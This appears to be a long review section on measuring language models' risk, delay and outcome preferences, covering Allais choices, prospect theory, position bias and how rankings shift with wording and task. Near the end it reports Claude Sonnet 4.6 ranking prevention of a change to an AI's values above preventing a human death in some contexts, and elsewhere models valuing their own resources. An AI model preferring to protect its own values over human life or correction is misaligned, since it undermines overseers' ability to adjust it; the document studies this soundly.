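An animal needs very little intelligence to choose consistently if it responds to each option with a single signal, such as how strongly the option tastes of food, and that signal doesn't depend on the alternatives or on a changing state. Intelligence becomes more useful when a chooser has to work out what the options are worth, as people do with lotteries and exchange rates. Among people, the link between consistency and cognitive test scores is strongest in roughly these cases.

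Intelligence does less to prevent inconsistency when two ways of asking draw attention to different features. The college students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments understood the bets well enough to price them, but most still put a higher price on bets they had rejected than on the ones they had chosen. A third of the economics undergraduates violated GARP when choosing between combinations of crisps and juice.

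## Risk, delay and human-like biases in language model choices

Expected utility theory requires more than avoiding preference cycles. Many people make choices that don't maximize expected utility under any utility function, and psychologists have described these patterns precisely enough to test for them in language models. Models learn from human writing, so a model that shows a human pattern may be repeating what people say about money rather than expressing its own attitude.

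### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that expose the problem. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later used a version with smaller sums. The first choice is between

- $2,400 for certain, and
- a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between

- a 34% chance of $2,400, and
- a 33% chance of $2,500.

Kahneman and Tversky asked people in Israel these questions, with the sums in Israeli pounds. In the first choice 82% took the certain money, and in the second 83% chose the option with the larger prize.

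No expected utility maximizer could make both of these choices. Let the utility of nothing be zero. Taking the certain money means that

$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400) \quad \Rightarrow \quad 0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500).$$

Taking the larger prize in the second choice implies that $0.33\,u(2500) > 0.34\,u(2400)$, the reverse of the inequality implied by the first choice. No utilities for the two sums are consistent with both choices.

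The second choice is the same as the first, except that a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a part that two gambles share can't affect which is better. The usual answers violate independence but not transitivity.

### What prospect theory adds

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe such choices, and revised it in 1992. It differs from expected utility in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and not as final amounts of wealth. They are loss-averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. In the standard version, a gain of size $x$ has value $x^{\alpha}$, a loss of the same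 size has value $-\lambda x^{\beta}$, and a probability $p$ gets the decision weight

$$w(p) = p^{\phi}\left[p^{\phi} + (1-p)^{\phi}\right]^{-1/\phi}.$$

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that, for a typical person, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.88, the loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ is 2.25, and $\phi$ is 0.61 for gains. With these values, losing $100 is as bad as winning about $250 is good. A 5% chance of winning gets a weight of 13%, and an 80% chance gets only 61%.

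Decision weights explain the Allais choices. Raising the chance of winning at least $2,400 from 99% to 100% increases the weight by 0.09, but raising the chance of winning from 33% to 34% increases it by only 0.005. The extra percentage point is therefore worth far more in the first choice than in the second.

The weights also explain why people both gamble and insure. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) lists the textbook examples. People tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they tend to prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $5. Both preferences tend to reverse when the same sums are losses.

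Someone with a fixed reference point can follow prospect theory and still have a transitive ranking of gambles. A reference point that changes with the wording is a more serious threat to coherence. If calling an outcome "200 saved" instead of "400 lost" changes what a person compares it with, her ranking depends on the description as well as the outcome.

### Portfolio choices in twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models for coherence and risk aversion together. Seven had open weights and five were proprietary, and all answered without reasoning first. Each question described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, and the model replied with one letter. The 170 portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

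For the open models, they read the logits of the letters A and B as utilities, so a single question yields a strength of preference. For most questions to the proprietary models, they sampled repeated answers instead. They assumed that the utility of a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where $\beta$ measures risk aversion (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in prospect theory). The logit gap between two portfolios should then be $\kappa$ times the difference in $V$, where $\kappa$ converts utility into logits. A regression of the gaps on the portfolios' features gives both numbers. To remove position bias, the researchers asked each question in both orders and took half the difference between the two gaps.

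They also scored each model from 0 to 1 on six diagnostics:

- **Completeness:** how much probability the model puts on the listed letters.
- **Reflexivity:** whether it is equally likely to pick A and B when both describe the same portfolio.
- **Monotonicity:** whether it favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- **Transitivity:** whether, after two comparisons that form a chain, the third agrees with them. Coin flips would score 0.5.
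- **Continuity:** whether the model passes through indifference as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than another to better.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third appears that is worse than both.

Every model scored 1.000 for monotonicity and continuity. All but the two Llama models scored at least 0.96 for completeness. The other results varied more:

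| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | $\kappa$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
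| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |

All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. For example, the fitted utilities imply that Qwen 3 8B would choose a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30% over one with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral 3 8B would choose the safer portfolio.

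The models did worst when something irrelevant changed. Most of them strongly favoured one position when the two portfolios were identical, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the first two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. A change that large can weaken a preference without reversing it, as when the odds fall from 1,500:1 to 100:1.

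Part of the variation in these two scores comes from how the researchers defined them. Both scores fall as logit gaps grow, so a model with large logits gets a worse score for the same proportional distortion. Among the open models, the score for irrelevant alternatives falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises, except for Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score but also the smallest logits. Its position bias is worth about 8 percentage points of expected return, half the range in the experiment. Buchanan and Foster's correction assumes that the bias is the same size for every pair. If that is right, listing a portfolio first could often decide an uncorrected choice. They consider the bias harmless, however, because it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks.

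### Setting a risk attitude by training

Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen risk attitude. For each pair of portfolios, they computed the logit gap implied by a target value of $\beta$ and adjusted the weights to bring the model's gap closer to it. They also penalized the model for favouring an option for its position, for putting probability on other tokens, and for changing the odds when a worse option appeared.

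One target was almost risk-neutral ($\beta = 0.0001$) and the other moderately risk-averse ($\beta = 0.0045$). On portfolio pairs the model hadn't seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper reports that both targets are inside the 95% confidence intervals, but they are just outside the intervals calculated from its standard errors. The differences between the estimates and the targets are too small to matter in practice.

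Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 in both versions. The score for irrelevant alternatives rose to 0.95 in the near-neutral version but fell from 0.92 to 0.80 in the other, so training to a target didn't always make the model more coherent. All the test questions were about portfolios, so it isn't clear whether the new attitude would affect advice about insurance or surgery.

### Framing and loss aversion

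Portfolio questions that give only a mean and a standard deviation can't reveal decision weights or loss aversion, so Zhu and his co-authors used explicit probabilities. They had Gemma 2 9B choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, then paired the one it chose with a new random gamble. After 3,000 choices, the gambles Gemma had chosen most often formed a map of its preferences.

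On such a map, lines connecting equally good gambles are straight and parallel under expected utility and fan out under prospect theory. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma's map resembled neither. But they compared the maps by eye and drew the prospect theory map with only one set of parameters, so other parameters might fit better. Gemma's map also looked different when it priced each gamble, which resembles the preference reversals seen in people.

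Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, fitted prospect theory's parameters to two small models. Loss aversion was about 0.5 for Llama 3 8B, so losses counted for less than gains, and about 1 for OLMo 2 7B. Neither figure is close to the human 2.25, and both barely changed with the age or gender of the person the model was imitating. OLMo's other parameters were also close to 1, as they would be for a chooser that values each gamble at its expected value. The sample prompt includes the expected value, so OLMo may have used it.

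Human-like patterns are easier to find when choices are set in stories. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 seven scenarios, each written once as gains and once as losses. The models always chose among three options with the same expected value: a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version.

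| Scenario | Took the safe option, gain version | Took the safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The first two scenarios fit the prediction, the merger shows almost no effect, and the career scenario shows the reverse. Models that reasoned at length were no less affected than the others. When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 almost always reported indifference. When he made them choose, they always took the certain option.

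He concludes that models acquire these biases along with language. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, though, because the two versions often describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to attack when far behind, whether or not he is loss-averse. The mathematical version may not be a fair comparison either. o3 treats the value of an outcome as proportional to its points in its answers, apparently because the problem defined it that way, which would make indifference the only correct answer.

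### Reasoning and expected value

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the axioms of expected utility theory. The usual Allais choices violate independence. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering.

The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. It switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble as soon as the gamble's expected value became higher. Its decision weights were close to the stated probabilities, and it showed little loss aversion. But it strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to one with unknown odds, as people often do. When prompted to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs.

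A model that always picks the higher expected value will satisfy all four axioms. Reasoning models may therefore score better because they calculate expected values, rather than because they have a settled attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues say that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. But Buchanan and Foster found high transitivity scores in such models, which suggests that these failures depend on the task and on whether researchers first correct for position bias.

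A model can also look cautious for reasons that have little to do with risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value:

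$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty.$$

People offer only small sums to play, and the models did too, with a median bid of $10 at a temperature of 0.7. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, its expected value was $21, and 26 of the 28 models based their bids on that figure.

Cutting off the largest prizes can't make a game more valuable, so anyone who would pay $10 for the full game shouldn't pay $21 for the shorter one. A likely explanation is that the models gave the usual human answer to the full game, a famous puzzle, but calculated a bid for the shorter one, where the calculation gives a finite answer. Asking the models to answer as a human lowered many bids, but Huang and colleagues report that it left most of these response patterns unchanged.

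Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested newer models on choices between a sure amount and an even chance of a higher or lower one. They measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as the gamble. In their basic test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that chose the gamble over 9 tokens but took 10 tokens over the gamble would score 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave nearly the same answers however the researchers worded or ordered the question, while Claude Opus 5's answers shifted by up to 1.5 tokens.

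All four frontier models in that comparison became more cautious with larger sums of money, so they didn't always maximize expected value. Opus 5 valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at roughly $8.5 million, below the expected value of $10 million. This caution isn't necessarily a bias, because expected utility theory allows an extra million dollars to matter less to someone who already has ten million.

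The story around a gamble affected some models much more than others. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when investing a teachers' pension fund. In another scenario, a model could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 10 or 80. Opus 5 chose 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as risk aversion, but a model that wanted less independence would make the same choice even if it were not averse to risk.

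Older models also departed from expected value more often, letting details of the story outweigh the numbers. Arithmetic errors don't seem to explain these departures. In most of the models examined, at least 93% of the answers that went against expected value stated an expected value, and the stated value was rarely wrong.

### Why the results differ

The studies asked for different kinds of answer to different kinds of question:

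| Study | Models | Options | Form of answer | Compared with expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 | Portfolios with a mean and standard deviation | One letter | Cautious |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 2 9B | Gambles with three prizes | One letter | Irregular |
| Payne | 5 | Three actions in a story | Decision with reasons | Depends on the story |
| Tak and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-4B | Sure sum or gamble | Choice after reasoning | Close |
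| Huang and colleagues | 28 | Price for a game | One number | Low, then exact |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 9 in the main tests | Sure amount or even gamble | Usually A or B | Mostly close |

Comparing a sure sum with an even gamble takes a short calculation with one obvious result, but choosing a portfolio by its return and standard deviation requires deciding how much return to give up for less risk. Writing about investment also contains a lot of advice to be careful, which may be why even GPT-5.6 Sol became cautious with a pension fund. The findings that all models are risk-averse and that many new ones are nearly risk-neutral can therefore both be right.

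The even gambles can't test whether a model gives too much weight to small probabilities. For that, researchers would need to vary the odds widely, or give current models the Allais choices with sums that don't appear in textbooks.

### Choices about delay

Economists describe impatience with a discount function, which reduces the value of a reward $r$ according to its delay $t$. The two standard forms are

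$$V_{\text{exponential}} = r e^{-kt}, \qquad V_{\text{hyperbolic}} = \frac{r}{1+kt}.$$

An exponential discounter's choice between two given payments depends only on the time between them, but a hyperbolic discounter can change her mind as both come closer. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter has a discount rate of $k = 0.013$ per day and can have $100 in 60 days or $130 in 90 days. The payments are worth $56.20 and $59.90 to her today, so she plans to wait for the $130. Sixty days later, she can have the $100 immediately or the $130 in 30 days. The $130 is then worth $93.50 to her, so she takes the $100. With exponential discounting at the same rate, she would prefer the $100 throughout.

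Mazeika and colleagues offered models a sum of money now or a larger sum later, and estimated how much larger the later sum had to be for the models to accept each delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and generally fitted larger models' choices better than an exponential curve did. People's choices also tend to follow a hyperbolic curve, but the experiment did not test whether the models change their minds as the payments get closer.

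Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found much more patience. On a standard questionnaire about delayed payments, the models' discount rates were below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human average of about 0.013. At 0.005, the person in the example would wait for the $130 even if she could have $100 immediately. The models may have chosen to wait because they have no obvious need for money soon, or they may just have compared the two sums and picked the larger.

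Most of the study concerns how one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, processes time. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the model's choice changed. This can show that a component affects the choice, which the linear probes of Mazeika and colleagues couldn't. Several methods pointed to the same set of components in the middle and upper layers. Adding a vector to the activations at one of these layers multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

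Although the model represented time in this way, it didn't always choose sensibly. In another test, it chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month payment could arrive in time, but the model picked the ten-year payment about half the time, mostly because of where it was listed. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, got at least 95% of these choices right. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that developers should control a model's time preference explicitly instead of leaving it to emerge from training.

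### Whose preferences are these?

A sceptic would say that a model's preference for a sure gain is evidence about people, because the model has read thousands of accounts of people with that preference. Asked a hypothetical question about money, the model may predict what a person would answer or what its user would want. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that training data contain many reports of human risk experiments, and that money is of little use to a model. They also found that some models change their answers depending on who benefits. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when the tokens were its own and 7.76 when they belonged to a person. At least part of its caution seems to come from guessing what someone else would prefer.

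The other answer is that the origin of a preference doesn't determine whose it is. People learn attitudes to money from their parents, and we don't call those attitudes imitations. If a preference is a disposition to choose, as Wang and colleagues define it, then a model that reliably picks safer portfolios prefers them, however it acquired that disposition. The fine-tuned Llama is a clear case, since we know where its risk attitude came from and that attitude still determines which portfolio it picks. An investor who delegates the decision to a model bears the results whether or not the model is imitating anyone.

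The second answer seems right about where the biases come from, but it also requires each bias to be a reasonably general disposition. The evidence for this is weak for loss aversion, which reverses from one story to another, and for the low bids in the St. Petersburg game. It is stronger for risk aversion about portfolios, which appeared in all twelve models, though only in one kind of question.

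A cleaner test would offer rewards that matter to a model and that people have written little about. Mikaelson and colleagues tried this by telling models that their tokens would determine how many processor cores they received, or how strongly their later answers would be steered towards helpfulness. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious about their own tokens, and GPT-5.6 didn't change. But no model received any processors, and training data contain plenty of fiction about what an AI would want.

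## Whether measured preferences survive changes of order, label, wording and task

A model can answer both a questionnaire and a reworded version of it coherently, yet rank the options differently in each. To check for this, researchers reorder the options, relabel them or paraphrase the prompt. The options themselves stay the same, so a chooser with settled preferences should rank them the same way. Researchers can also change the task, for example by having a model pick a country for a news article and then for a Reddit post, but then the model may have a good reason to choose differently.

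### What position bias does to a measured preference

Suppose a model's utility for $x$ is higher than its utility for $y$ by 1, and the model also has a bias of 5 towards whichever option comes first:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = 5 + (u_{\text{first}} - u_{\text{second}}).$$

When $x$ comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are $5 + 1 = 6$, so it wins 99.8% of the time. When $y$ comes first, the log-odds of choosing $y$ are $5 - 1 = 4$, so $x$ wins 1.8% of the time. On average over the two orders, $x$ wins 51% of the time. Without the bias, it would win 73% of the time.

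Averaging the two percentages preserves the direction of the preference but makes the model look almost indifferent, at 51%. A researcher can recover the strength of the preference by averaging the log-odds instead. The log-odds of choosing $x$ are 6 in one order and −4 in the other. Their average, 1, is the utility difference, and half the gap between them, 5, is the position bias. A Bradley–Terry model with a position term estimates the utility differences and the bias for many pairs at once.

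This works best when researchers can read the logits. If they instead sampled ten answers in each order, the model in the example would pick the option listed first all 20 times in about 81% of experiments. Those answers alone couldn't show which option it prefers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that when a language model judges which of two responses is better, averaging over both orders multiplies the apparent strength of its preferences by about $1 - D^2$ if the responses are close in quality. Here $D$ is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has $D = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so its preferences look only 36% as strong as they are. The formula closely matched the shrinkage in 15 real judges, on prompts that the researchers hadn't used to estimate the biases.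 One other judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, picked the first response more than 99% of the time.

If the bias varies between topics, averaging can create the appearance of a preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which language models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Across 27 runs, models picked the same position in both orders for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B did this for 72% of the product descriptions it had written itself, but for only 26% of those by other models. Averaging pulled the rate at which it chose its own descriptions towards 50%, so it seemed to choose them about 20 percentage points less often than other models' descriptions. Among items where the order made no difference, it chose its own 2 points more often.

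A fitted position term can separate position from preference only if the experiment's design allows it, and *DIAL* (2026) gives the exact condition for the Bradley–Terry model. Showing even one pair in both orders is enough. But if every comparison lists a human text first and a model's text second, a preference for human writing can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position.

A single position term also fits badly when the bias varies between pairs. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, Qwen 3 8B had an average bias of 0.30 towards the first option on one set of pairs and 0.97 towards the second option on another.

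Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain themselves first, the bias grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63. These figures are in logits, so position would matter more to the final choices only if the models' preferences didn't strengthen by as much.

### Does answering A both times mean indifference?

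Critics of *Utility Engineering* pointed out that reversing the order of the options changed some answers. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to choose between receiving $30 and a person being saved from terminal illness. When the money was listed second, the model chose it 68% of the time. When the money was listed first, the model chose the person being saved 99.999% of the time.

We can correct these figures as in the worked example. The log-odds of choosing the life are −0.75 in one order and 11.51 in the other. The bias towards the second option is half the difference, 6.1, and the preference for the life is the average, 5.4. Without the bias, GPT-4o mini would choose the life 99.5% of the time, whereas averaging the percentages gives 66%. So the model may strongly prefer saving the life, although position affected its answers even more. These figures are uncertain, however, because later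 runs of the same prompt sometimes gave about 60% for the money and sometimes about 90% for the life, and Mazeika reported more than 95% for the life.

Mazeika and colleagues responded in Appendix G, which argues that models answer A (or B) in both orders to express indifference when the prompt doesn't let them say they are indifferent. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. At $1,000 it took the car, at $3,000 it answered A in both orders, and at $10,000 it took the money in both orders. They also found that averaging the answers over both orders made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

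If answering A expresses indifference, it should happen only when the options are almost equally good. GPT-4o shouldn't do it at both $2,000 and $5,000, because it presumably prefers $5,000 to $2,000 and so can't value the car the same as both. If the bias is instead a constant added to the log-odds, it could determine the answer over a wide range of sums. The logits would show the same bias when the model has a clear preference, and the log-odds would keep rising with the sum even while the answer stayed A.

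The three sums that Mazeika and colleagues report fit both explanations. The improvement in prediction also fits both. A Thurstonian model has no term for position, and averaging removes most of the effect of position whatever its cause. Comparing averaging with a fitted position term would be more informative.

Buchanan and Foster's data come closer to testing the two explanations. They showed seven open models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position each time. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that their fitted utilities rated as equal. Both explanations predict this pattern. But the 14% figure undermines Buchanan and Foster's argument that position bias is harmless because it affects only choices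 between identical portfolios.

The logits give better evidence about whether the bias appears only when a model is indifferent. Buchanan and Foster took the pairs that involved a trade-off, sorted them by difficulty and split them into thirds. Llama 3.1 70B's average bias was 0.56, and it differed by only 0.07 between the thirds with the largest and smallest bias. We would expect such a small difference if the bias were constant, but not if it appeared only when the model was indifferent. Gemma 2 9B's average bias was 0.79 and the difference was 0.90, so its bias is not constant. The indifference explanation therefore looks wrong for at least Llama 3.1 70B, although it could still be right for GPT-4o.

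The dispute matters less for ranking outcomes than for claims about how strongly a model prefers something or whether it is indifferent, because averaging usually keeps the direction of each preference under either explanation.

### Labels, wording and language

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept similar utilities after other surface changes. They relabelled the options (Red and Blue, 1 and 2, X and Y), added typos, rephrased the question and translated it from English into six other languages. In another test, they placed the question after long logs of unrelated software engineering work. They report high correlations between the fitted utilities in every case.

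Utilities measured under two wordings can be highly correlated and still differ in important ways. If a new wording doubled every utility, the correlation would be exactly 1. The correlation can also easily be high when the two wordings disagree about most pairs of similar outcomes, if the list includes outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a free kayak.

Different labels seem to matter little, at least in the portfolio task, where Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they replaced A and B with random tokens. Wording mattered more for some models. Buchanan and Foster compared their standard prompt with a compact list and with a version that replaced words such as "choose" with synonyms such as "select". The table gives each model's risk aversion ($\beta$, where higher means more cautious):

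| Model | Standard | Compact list | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 has nearly the same attitude to risk in all three versions. Llama 3.1 8B is among the most cautious models with the standard prompt, but almost neutral about risk when the same numbers are presented in a compact list. Its transitivity score is at least 0.97 in every version, so a researcher who used only one wording would see a coherent preference and could not tell that it depended on the layout.

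*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also found that the effect of paraphrasing depends on the model. The study used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for features such as a view or access to a club. The estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little between paraphrases, while those for Llama 3.3 70B varied widely and were sometimes negative, as if the model would pay to avoid the feature.

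Questionnaires with rating scales seem to give less stable results than choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measured models' values with five versions of each prompt. The standard deviation between versions averaged 9.3% of the mean score on a standard 40-item values questionnaire, compared with 2.5% when models made decisions in concrete scenarios. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), reversing a survey's answer scale, or asking for an answer's label instead of its text, often changed models' answers by more than people's answers differ between cultures.

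The evidence on language is mixed. *Knowing But Not Doing* found that each model's value profile correlated at between 0.954 and 0.991 across languages. But *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' positions on a political questionnaire shifted with the language. Some of these shifts came from the wording of particular items. GPT-3.5, for example, scored 2.125 points further right on economic questions in one language than in another, but the difference was −0.031 after the researchers paraphrased the questionnaire.

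In the same study, answers to the original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.79 to 0.97. With correlations in this range, a total score can still shift, because small changes in the same direction on many items add up.

### Giving the model a task

Models usually make choices while writing or doing something for people, rather than when asked which of two outcomes they prefer. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes those choices. Five models made more than 1.2 million pairwise choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The researchers named the task in one line before the options and, in another line after them, told the model to reason within it. They let the model reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and presented every pair in both orders.

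In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and two were factual (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). For each model and trait, the researchers compared the model's choices between every pair of contexts, making 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

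Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased prompts and at different temperatures. Paraphrasing produced significant changes in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), and changing the task in 22 of 60 (37%). Thirty comparisons are too few to estimate the effect of paraphrasing precisely, but changing the task clearly had a larger effect.

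Some shifts went the same way in all five models. Compared with its own average, each model ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video script and lower when it had no task. The bare question with no task, which most earlier studies used, is therefore not a neutral baseline.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes and followed the design of Mazeika and colleagues. The language models compared every pair, and the researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Still, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The average move was about 2.5 places out of 50.

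The ranking was least stable among outcomes about human life, each of which was either preventing one death or adding one year of life in one of seven regions. In Qwen3 30B, the rank correlation for these outcomes was only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. Outcomes this similar probably have close utilities, so even small changes will reorder them. But the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* are about comparisons like these, such as between lives in different countries.

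Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, here meaning the ratio of two outcomes' utilities when "no change" is assigned a utility of zero. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest exchange rate across contexts by the smallest. The median of these quotients, averaged over the five models, was 2.47.

| Model | Country comparisons that changed (of 60) | Outcome ranks that changed | Exchange rate, largest ÷ smallest (median) |
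|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12.0% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17.4% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29.4% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 3.68 |

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Sampling noise would produce some spread, and a ratio becomes very unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. Repeating a single context five times and doing the same calculation would show how much of the 2.47 is noise. These are ratios of utilities, whereas the rates that Mazeika and colleagues derived from logarithmic curves are numbers of lives traded for one another. Those rates could vary more, because they depend exponentially on differences in utility.

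Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings changed greatly with context. When it was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only the bare question would have missed this.

### Conditional preferences and incoherent ones

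A woman can recommend one film to her boss and another to her sister without contradicting herself, because her recommendation depends on who will watch the film. She may have a stable ranking for each of them. A model's preferences could depend on the task in the same way. Its utility would then be $u(x, c)$, where $x$ is the outcome and $c$ is the context, and its choices could be transitive within every context even if they differed between contexts.

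This is plausible because Trhlik and colleagues prompted the model to complete a piece of writing. When Claude picks the change to an AI's values over the death, it may be choosing the better subject for a school essay. If so, the choice is weak evidence of which event Claude would prevent.

But this defence can't cover every change in a model's answers. Anyone who claims a preference is conditional needs to say why the context matters. There is often a reason to answer differently for a new audience, but not when a question is only paraphrased, so Llama 3.1 8B's changing attitude to risk is hard to defend this way.

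The factual traits are a useful check, because the country with the higher life expectancy is the same whether the model is writing for a newspaper or for Reddit. Yet the models' answers changed in 31% of comparisons on factual traits, not much less than the 40% on subjective ones. Claude's answers changed in 14 of 20 factual comparisons and 19 of 40 subjective ones. A sensible adjustment to the audience can't explain the changes on factual traits. Those changes may be small, however, since a significance test can detect slight changes in a model that usually answers consistently. The gap between the average ranks of the Global North and South moved by only 0.4 places on factual traits, compared with 1.9 on subjective ones.

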